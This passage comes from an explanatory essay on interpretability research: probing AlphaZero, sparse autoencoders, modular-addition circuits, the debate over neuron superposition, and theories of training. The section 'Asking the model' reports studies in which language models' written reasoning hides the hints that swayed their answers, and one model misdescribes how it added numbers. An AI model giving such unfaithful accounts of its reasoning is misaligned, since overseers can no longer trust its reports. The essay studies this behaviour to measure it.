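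The match with human concepts was incomplete, as some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to predict from any layer. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's measure of material (roughly, who has the more valuable pieces) became harder to predict from the later layers. The preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues' *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), suggests that such drops may occur because the network uses information in an early calculation and then discards it, or because it stores the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. A probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

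A probe's success is ambiguous too. As McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, a probe can't distinguish a concept from something else that usually goes with it. Changing the board would help separate the two, but in some positions there is no way to remove a threat to the queen without putting the king in check. Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept to choose its moves.

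### Changing the internal activity

Suppose neurons A and B both output 1 when a photograph contains grass and 0 otherwise. The next layer multiplies A's output by 2 and B's by 0, then adds the results. A probe can detect grass perfectly from B, but the network doesn't use B, so setting B to zero changes nothing. Setting A to zero lowers the sum by 2 for every photograph with grass.

In an intervention, researchers run an input through the network and change the activity at a chosen point. They may set it to zero, replace it with the activity from a different input or add something to it. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the researchers compare the new output with the original. If the output changes as they predicted, they have evidence that the network uses that activity. Researchers who break networks down into circuits rely heavily on this method.

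Interventions can understate or overstate a neuron's importance. If the next layer needed only one of the two grass neurons to be active, setting A to zero would change nothing, even though the network does use A. McGrath and colleagues also warn that altered activity may be so unlike anything the network normally produces that its later layers compute nonsense. The output may then change only because the researchers disrupted the network. Comparing the result with the effect of a random change of the same size helps to rule this out.

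Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried an intervention on AlphaZero. They began by finding a direction for each of several known strategic themes, meaning a list of weights, one per neuron, whose weighted sum is higher when the theme is present. They then shifted the network's activity in that direction while it solved puzzles on the same theme. If z is the original activity and v the direction, the new activity is

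(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

where ‖z‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors, and α and β set the strength of the change. A suitable shift made the network choose a correct move more often. Directions that had identified their theme more accurately also improved its play more, which would be surprising if any disturbance had the same effect. This suggests that AlphaZero uses these directions to choose moves, which probing alone couldn't show.

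### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Ordinary probes can only test for concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't have. They started with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they looked for a direction in the network's activations, using as few neurons as possible, along which the line of play selected by AlphaZero's search scored at least as high as the rejected lines at every step. For example, if two neurons output 3 and 1 in the selected line but 1 and 1 in a rejected one, the first neuron is enough to distinguish them.

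The researchers rejected 97.6% of the directions they found as no use for teaching. To test a direction, they collected positions that illustrated it and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They then checked whether activity from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct each remaining direction better than activity from human games could, and dropped 27.1% of these directions as not new enough.

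The human students were Kramnik and three other top grandmasters, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper doesn't identify which player got which score.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards (new puzzles) |
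|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a sensible square immediately. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and gain an advantage. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". He had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but he then solved two of four new ones.

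The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The study had only four players and about four puzzles per concept at each stage, and Schut and colleagues describe it only as a proof of concept. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty, although the researchers divided them between the two stages at random. The practice may also have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. The researchers think top players are less prone to this, but they didn't test it with a comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions. They did have such a group for the artificial students. But the scores may understate what the players learned, since some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

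Because the puzzles were new, the grandmasters probably hadn't just memorised the answers. But solving them shows a skill, which a person can have without being able to explain it. The researchers themselves found the concepts hard to put into words, and they admit that it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a magazine article, reports that it is difficult to tell how complete the players' understanding was. It adds that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably not be satisfied with methods they couldn't fully explain to their peers.

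It is also unclear how much researchers gained by looking inside AlphaZero's network. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found human Go players had improved since superhuman programs appeared, and it credits the programs' unconventional strategies. People can study those strategies in the programs' games without examining any neurons.

### Asking the model

A language model can also explain its answers in words, and many now write out their reasoning first. The explanation may be wrong, as with the model that described carrying digits when it had added two numbers by another method. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer.

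*Lie to Me* (2026) uses hints to test whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they count it as influenced. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which the written reasoning openly acknowledges the hint. If a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and acknowledges the hint in 50 of those cases, its faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 800 questions don't count because there is no sign that the hint mattered. The study used six types of hint on 12 models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. It also cites an earlier finding that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily accurate.

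Chance can distort this measure. A model that picks its words at random may change its answer the second time even without a hint. If it would do so on 9% of 1,000 four-option questions, choosing evenly among the other three options, it will switch to the hinted answer about 30 times by chance. In those cases the hint had no influence to disclose, but they still count against the model. A high rate doesn't prove full disclosure either, because an explanation that mentions the hint may leave out everything else that affected the answer.

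To test whether a model can introspect, researchers create an internal state that they know about. They find the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as the ocean, add it to the model's activity and ask whether the model notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can answer such questions accurately in some circumstances.

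Adding the ocean pattern could make a model talk about oceans without detecting any change in itself, so researchers have to grade its answers carefully. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) counts an answer only if the model says it noticed an injected thought about the right word or a closely related one. Saying only that it detects the word doesn't count, because that could refer to a physical object.

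The wording of the question can greatly affect the result. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a model with 32 billion parameters while it processed earlier text, removed the concept and then asked the model whether one had been injected. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the researchers added an explanation of how a model might have access to its earlier internal states, these probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. "Yes" was then about 50 times as likely after an injection as without one, but the model still missed most injections.

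These results show that some of what a model reports about itself can depend on its actual internal state, but they are much weaker evidence that its everyday explanations are accurate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* warns that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation and the results may not carry over to ordinary use. Noticing that something has disturbed a calculation is also much easier than describing how the calculation works.

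## Can a network be broken down into understandable parts?

A model's account of its own workings is unreliable, so some researchers try to reconstruct its algorithm from the weights, as an engineer might work out what a program does from its machine code. They call this mechanistic interpretability. Their clearest success has been with a very small network that does only one kind of sum.

### A network that adds on a circle

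Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained networks to add numbers on a clock with 113 positions, where 100 + 20 is 7 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). (Liu and Lu later used the same task with wrong training answers.) The networks were transformers, the design behind language models. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of ordinary neurons, which process each token separately. The network they studied most closely had one layer of each type and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

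The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen. Its accuracy on these rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to turn numbers into angles. Pick a whole number k and let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the number a by the cosine and sine of wa, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It then combines the coordinates for a and b using the formula

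cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. The result is the point at angle w(a + b). The clock's wrap-around takes care of itself, because adding 113 to a number moves its point through exactly k full turns.

For every possible answer c, the network then calculates cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 if c is correct, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns, and less than 1 otherwise. But some wrong answers score close to 1. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112, just one short of 113. Adding the scores for several values of k solves this. The network mainly used five values. The table shows the total scores they give to four possible answers to 100 + 20, assuming all five count equally.

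| k | c = 7 (correct) | c = 8 | c = 15 | c = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 5 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

All five waves peak at the right answer, 7, and partly cancel everywhere else. The next-highest scores are for 23 and 104, each 16 places away from 7, and they are only about half as high.

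The researchers checked this account by changing the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency closely matched the neuron's output. Replacing all 433 outputs with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output scores badly hurt its performance, but keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%. When the researchers blocked the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

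### What happens during grokking

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved during training. They measured how well each copy did using only the five key frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums with those frequencies removed.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it gradually developed the circular method, but its test loss hardly changed because the memorised answers were still interfering. Weight decay then removed most of what the network had memorised, since the circular method needs smaller weights, and test accuracy rose sharply. This jump therefore came at the end of a gradual change in the weights. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, these networks never generalised in this way. With enough training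 data, they generalised without the delay.

The method took a lot of manual work, and its results don't automatically carry over to other networks, even those trained on the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition.

### Neurons that respond to several things

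In larger networks, researchers began by looking for the role of each neuron. Some roles were easy to find in InceptionV1, an early image network, but one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If most neurons are like this, a list of what each one responds to won't explain how the network works.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Suppose a network has only two numbers to represent three features: a car, a cat and a tree. It can represent the car as (1, 0), the cat as (−0.5, 0.87) and the tree as (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120 degrees apart. A later neuron can detect the car by multiplying the first number by 1 and the second by 0, then adding the results. This gives 1 for the car and −0.5 for the cat or the tree, and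 the neuron's nonlinear function turns the −0.5 into zero. Two similar neurons can detect the cat and the tree.

This works perfectly if only one of the three is present. When a car and a cat appear together, they give (0.5, 0.87), and their detectors each output only 0.5. Superposition is therefore most useful for features that rarely occur together. It is also more useful in big networks, because a list of thousands of numbers allows a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other and so hardly interfere.

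A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. A layer with two neurons might represent cars as (1, 1) and cats as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, but the layer has only as many features as neurons, and the two directions don't interfere.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose. Its input x is the list of numbers that represents one token at some point in the model. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one number for each feature in its dictionary, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

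f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Gradient descent sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Researchers fix each column's length at 1 because training could otherwise make the penalty tiny by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

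The penalty leads training to favour a dictionary with an entry for the cat direction above, (−0.5, 0.87). That dictionary can represent the cat with one active feature with a value of 1, while a dictionary whose entries each point along one of the two coordinates needs two active features, with values that add up to 1.37. The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate how strongly the cat is present. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the cat feature has a value of 0.9 instead of 1.

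In 2024, Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was then selling. According to a summary in the forum thread *i am the golden gate bridge*, the researchers found millions of concepts, and the features responded to the same concept in different languages and in both text and images. When the researchers set a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge far above its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge, so the feature affected the model's behaviour.

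A dictionary can contain many recognisable features and still leave out much of what the model does. One test is to replace the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this usually made a language model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That was the effect of one autoencoder at one layer, and studying a whole circuit requires several. Autoencoders have improved since then, but researchers have found that the usual summary scores can be high even for autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, so a good score doesn't prove that the features reflect anything the model has learned.

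### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A dictionary of features doesn't show how a model computes one feature from another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for drawing attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another and the output for a single prompt. The researchers trained a network of sparse features to imitate the model's neuron layers. For each prompt, they calculated how much every active feature contributed to later ones and dropped the weak connections. They suppressed some features in the original model to check whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

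One graph showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some features estimated the answer as roughly 92, while others used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together these are enough to give 95, because any ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, include exactly one that ends in 5. In Gyges's example, this same model described carrying the 1 when asked for its method.

The researchers said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs included error terms for activity that the imitation had failed to reproduce, and they didn't explain why the attention layers moved information from some tokens and not others. Anthropic later released tools for making these graphs, which people can explore on the website Neuronpedia, as Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* demonstrates.

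### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In 2025, two groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the autoencoders did badly.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages. An ordinary linear probe, trained directly on the model's activity, was almost perfect, even on kinds of message absent from its training data. A probe limited to a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it still did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds of message. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority after this.

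The AxBench benchmark tested how well different methods could detect a concept in a language model's activity and steer the model's answers towards it. For steering, asking the model in the prompt worked best. For detection, one of the best methods was to average the model's activity over examples with the concept and subtract the average over examples without it. Autoencoders weren't competitive on either task. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page at Stanford, mentions a reply whose title says autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

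These tests somewhat disadvantaged autoencoders, because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had examples of it, and a method trained on those examples is hard to beat. Autoencoders are mainly useful for finding features nobody thought to look for, which neither test measured. But the results count against the idea that the autoencoders had found the model's true features, since a true feature for harmful intent should have made a good detector.

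### Are the neurons already clean?

Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, and Chris Olah found the original example of superposition in 2019. Cammarata is now at the interpretability startup Goodfire. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers, himself included, misread that example and that neurons are a good unit of study after all.

In the original example, InceptionV1's car feature appeared to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, and the researchers thought the network was storing it there for later neurons to recover. But according to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and nobody seems to have published a second circuit of this kind. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars simply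 detects a V shape that both share.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. Cammarata tested superposition more directly by making the network smaller or larger. Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated features. Instead, neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, and neurons in larger networks covered particular kinds.

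Language models had seemed even less promising. In a 2023 study by Anthropic, the median neuron in a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

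*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) uses "pole" to mean either of the two signs that a neuron's output can have. The simple neurons described earlier never have a negative output, but neurons in most current language models can. Such a neuron calculates two weighted sums. It passes one, the gate, through a smooth version of ReLU and multiplies the result by the other. If the gate is 3, the output is about 5.7 when the other sum is 2 and about −5.7 when it is −2. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its output and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input. A negative output therefore subtracts what a positive one would add, and the two signs can have different roles.

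Cammarata's figures come from audits that the essay calls preliminary, and they depend on the threshold the researchers set for counting an activation. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose its output is 10 for the Titanic, 3 for other voyages and 1 for steam engines. It would count as responding to one subject with a threshold of 5, but to three related subjects with a threshold of 0.5.

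It also matters whether the threshold is a percentage of a neuron's maximum output or a percentile of all its outputs. If a neuron responds strongly to one token in 1,000, the top 3% of its outputs will contain 29 weak responses for every strong one. Researchers must also decide what counts as one job, for example whether responding to similar idioms in two languages does. Cammarata regards the 90% as a rough indication and thinks it matters more why a neuron responds to several things. Many neurons' roles seem to have grown during training. One first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters are not adjacent.

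This account is plausible, but explanations like it are easy to invent afterwards, because almost any two things have something in common that an imaginative researcher could probably find. A good explanation should also predict the neuron's response to new inputs, such as other V shapes.

### Tests of the claim

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published such tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called the router picks a few experts for each token.

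They first set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron outputs to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Next they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. They grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

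AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. Using only the description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the third test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong outputs with values that a model had predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, where 100% is the most the procedure could undo.

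The second result is the most impressive, because a description that only rationalised old examples would be unlikely to produce record activations. The 95% figure is less impressive, because passages about Colorado are easy to distinguish from random text. Predicting which of two passages about Colorado activates the neuron would be harder. The descriptions work best for strong outputs, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

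Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in this question. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That interest makes evidence from other groups more valuable.

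Some of it supports Goodfire. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons could be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs alone suggest two unrelated functions, but in both cases it adds the word "John" to the output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

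Superposition could still be common elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, all writing to a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers, so they can't all write in directions at right angles to one another. If Linsefors is right, researchers can study neurons without an autoencoder but may still need one to read the residual stream.

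### How many neurons does one word take?

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. The inneratom-ai group repeated the test on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the group counted how many of the strongest neurons it had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The table shows the results for the four model families that don't use a mixture of experts.

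| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply. A single token involved 286,000 neurons, and reading their labels at one per second would take more than three days.

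The group also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure excluded a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, but ranking all the neurons together would have required only 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group hasn't yet tested whether this is also true of Goodfire's model.

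The 90% estimate could still be right, and inneratom-ai plans to test it separately. Each of the 286,000 neurons could have one clear function. The count also includes every neuron needed to keep predictions accurate across ordinary text, and a particular aspect of a prediction may depend on far fewer.

### From parts to the whole

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that work together. They ran 10 million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded which neurons most affected each prediction and grouped the neurons that repeatedly appeared together. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

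Removing those six neurons changed the probability of the model's top choice by an average of 42 percentage points. In the reverse test, the researchers kept the six, along with four neurons that matter for many kinds of prompt, and removed the other 86,000 or so in the same layers. The probability changed by only 8 points. Removing one of the six had almost no effect because the others made up for it, so testing them one at a time would have missed their role.

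Shilov and colleagues cite the discovery that 28 other neurons in one layer of the same model add numbers, both in ordinary sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. These neurons fall into groups with different periods, much like the frequencies in Nanda's tiny network, so that network was a better guide to large models than it might have seemed.

The groups account for only a small part of what the model does. On new prompts, they explained the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers to the prediction 10.3% of the time, and of at least 12 layers 3.3% of the time. All five researchers are affiliated with Goodfire, so a commercial motive can't explain the low figures. Some of the remaining computation may not involve small groups of neurons, or the method may have missed the groups.

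Olah had anticipated this problem in a 2024 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research. He wrote that he would once have called superposition the field's most important problem. The next was how to turn an understanding of the parts into an understanding of the whole model.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* describes reactions to Cammarata's essay that are mostly about this second problem. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His estimate is compatible with clear labels for 90% of neuron poles if understanding a model means being able to explain how its neurons together produce its answers. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make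 the underlying problems any easier. He doesn't dismiss the field, though, and wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that its success stories were multiplying fast. The November paper has since tested part of the hunch but leaves the problem of combining the parts mostly unsolved.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

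Another objection is that the descriptions come from text researchers happened to run through the model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one purpose of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that responded only to Colorado across billions of tokens might respond to something else in a situation the text didn't cover.

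Partial knowledge of the neurons can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness autoencoders had also shown. They were more helpful when nobody knew in advance what to look for. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into a model. They also gave evidence that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, had only hidden it.

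## Can theory predict what training will produce?

Interpretability researchers examine a network after training. A theory of learning would let them calculate some of its properties beforehand. Simon and colleagues, who see complexity rather than hidden parts as the main obstacle, argue that such a theory is emerging and call it "learning mechanics". The name comes from statistical mechanics, which physicists use to predict the pressure of a gas without following individual molecules. Learning mechanics is similarly meant to predict averages over many weights and examples, such as the test loss, rather than explain what each neuron does.

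Simon and colleagues draw their evidence from five kinds of work: simplified networks with exact solutions, limits in which networks become infinitely large, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings such as the step size, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks.

### Which pattern comes first?

A deep linear network leaves out the nonlinear functions, so it can compute only what a single layer could. But training adjusts several layers at once, so the network learns differently from a one-layer model.

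Suppose a network has to learn two separate patterns. The first output should be 3 times the first input, and the second output should equal the second input. In a two-layer network, each pattern depends on the product of two weights, u. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both change slowly while they are small. If the two weights start equal, the steps are tiny and the loss is half the squared error, the product grows at the rate

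2u(s − u)

where s is the target, 3 or 1. (This assumes independent inputs with an average square of 1.) The table shows how much of each pattern the network has learned if both products start at 0.001. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Time | Two layers, strong pattern (s = 3) | Two layers, weak pattern (s = 1) | One layer, either pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
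| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The one-layer model, which starts from zero, learns both patterns at the same relative speed. The two-layer network has almost finished learning the strong pattern before it makes much progress on the weak one. Simon and colleagues credit the general result to a 2014 analysis by Andrew Saxe and others, who solved the equations for suitable starting weights and inputs.

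Nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. This may help them generalise if the strong patterns are real and the weak ones are mostly noise. But a strong pattern is only one that correlates strongly with the answer, so a network could also learn a shortcut first, such as relying on the marker in the corner of an X-ray.

### Infinitely wide networks

Another way to simplify a network is to imagine a layer with infinitely many neurons. Suppose a layer has n neurons, each with an output of 1 or −1, and the next neuron multiplies each output by a random weight of size about 1 and adds up the results. The sum is typically about √n, so dividing it by √n keeps the output at around 1, however wide the layer is.

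Suppose training has to raise that output by 1. If every weight moves by δ in the direction that raises the output, the sum rises by nδ and the output by √n × δ. With 10,000 neurons, δ only has to be 0.01. As the layer gets wider, the change needed in each weight shrinks towards zero, but together the changes still raise the output by 1.

This makes the mathematics much easier. If the weights hardly move, the output is almost exactly a linear function of their changes, and training becomes a form of linear regression. The network can still compute a complicated function of its input. The course of training depends on a quantity called the neural tangent kernel:

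K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how fast the output for input x changes with each weight, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. If the lists for two examples are (1, 2) and (2, 0.5), the kernel is 3. If they are (1, 2) and (2, −1), it is 0, and a small step on one example doesn't change the output for the other. In an infinitely wide network of this kind, the kernel stays fixed during training, so researchers can calculate the final predictions without training the network.

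But such a network doesn't learn features. Its inner neurons respond to a photograph almost exactly as they did with their random starting weights, so it could never have formed edge filters like AlexNet's. Researchers call this kind of training "lazy". Theories based on this limit also tend to overestimate how many examples a real network needs. Simon and colleagues think the lack of feature learning suggests this is the wrong limit to study.

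If the sum is divided by n instead of √n, moving every weight by δ raises the output by only δ. Each weight therefore has to move by about 1, as much as its original size, however wide the layer is. The output starts close to zero, and the features change during training. This "rich" limit is more realistic than the lazy one but harder to solve. The lazy limit may still be useful for language models, because there is some evidence that fine-tuning, the extra training developers give a model after pretraining, changes it in a nearly linear way.

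### Choosing the step size

Developers can't afford to train a huge model many times to find the best step size, or learning rate. They would rather find it on a small model, but the best value can depend on the model's width. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each about 1, and an update moves each weight by 0.01 in the helpful direction. The sum changes by about 1. With 10,000 inputs, the same update would change it by about 100, so the step has to be 100 times smaller to have the same effect.

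Maximal update parametrisation, or µP, builds corrections of this kind into each layer. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment with transformers of different widths, trained on a small collection of text. With the usual set-up, the best step size fell as the networks got wider. With µP it stayed nearly constant, so developers could choose it on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and use it for a wide one.

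This is probably the theory's best practical success so far, but it is weaker evidence for the more elaborate mathematics, since a calculation for one neuron already gives much of the answer. The theory also describes the infinite-width limit and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

The step size also affects the path training takes. The one-weight network from earlier predicts wx, where x is 2 and the right answer is 6. The curvature of its loss, the rate at which the gradient changes as w changes, is 8. With step size η, each update multiplies the distance from the solution by 1 − 8η. For η = 0.1 this factor is 0.2, and the weight settles quickly. For η = 0.3 it is −1.4, so the weight overshoots further each time. In general, training on a loss of this shape is stable only if the curvature is below 2/η.

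A large network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and researchers call the largest curvature its sharpness. In experiments with three network designs on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set for every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and stayed there while the loss kept falling. Researchers call this the edge of stability. One might expect successful training to keep the sharpness well below 2/η. A step size of 0.02 gives a plateau near 100, and halving the step size doubles the plateau.

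Training doesn't diverge, because the loss isn't a simple parabola. The weights swing from side to side, and this pushes them towards flatter regions. Equations based on this idea closely match the path of the weights in real networks. But nobody has explained quantitatively why the sharpness of realistic networks rises in the first place. Researchers also haven't fully extended the equations to training on small random batches, and they don't know how the curvature affects which features a network learns.

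### Do different networks learn the same thing?

A theory would be more useful if it applied to many model designs. Simon and colleagues cite diffusion models with quite different architectures that produced nearly identical images when given the same starting noise. Language and vision models also seem to represent things more similarly as they improve, although this result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

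The common factor may be the data. Photographs and recordings share many statistical regularities, and different networks may be finding the same ones. In that case, a theory of networks would also require a theory of what photographs and sentences have in common, and nobody has one yet.

### Scaling laws

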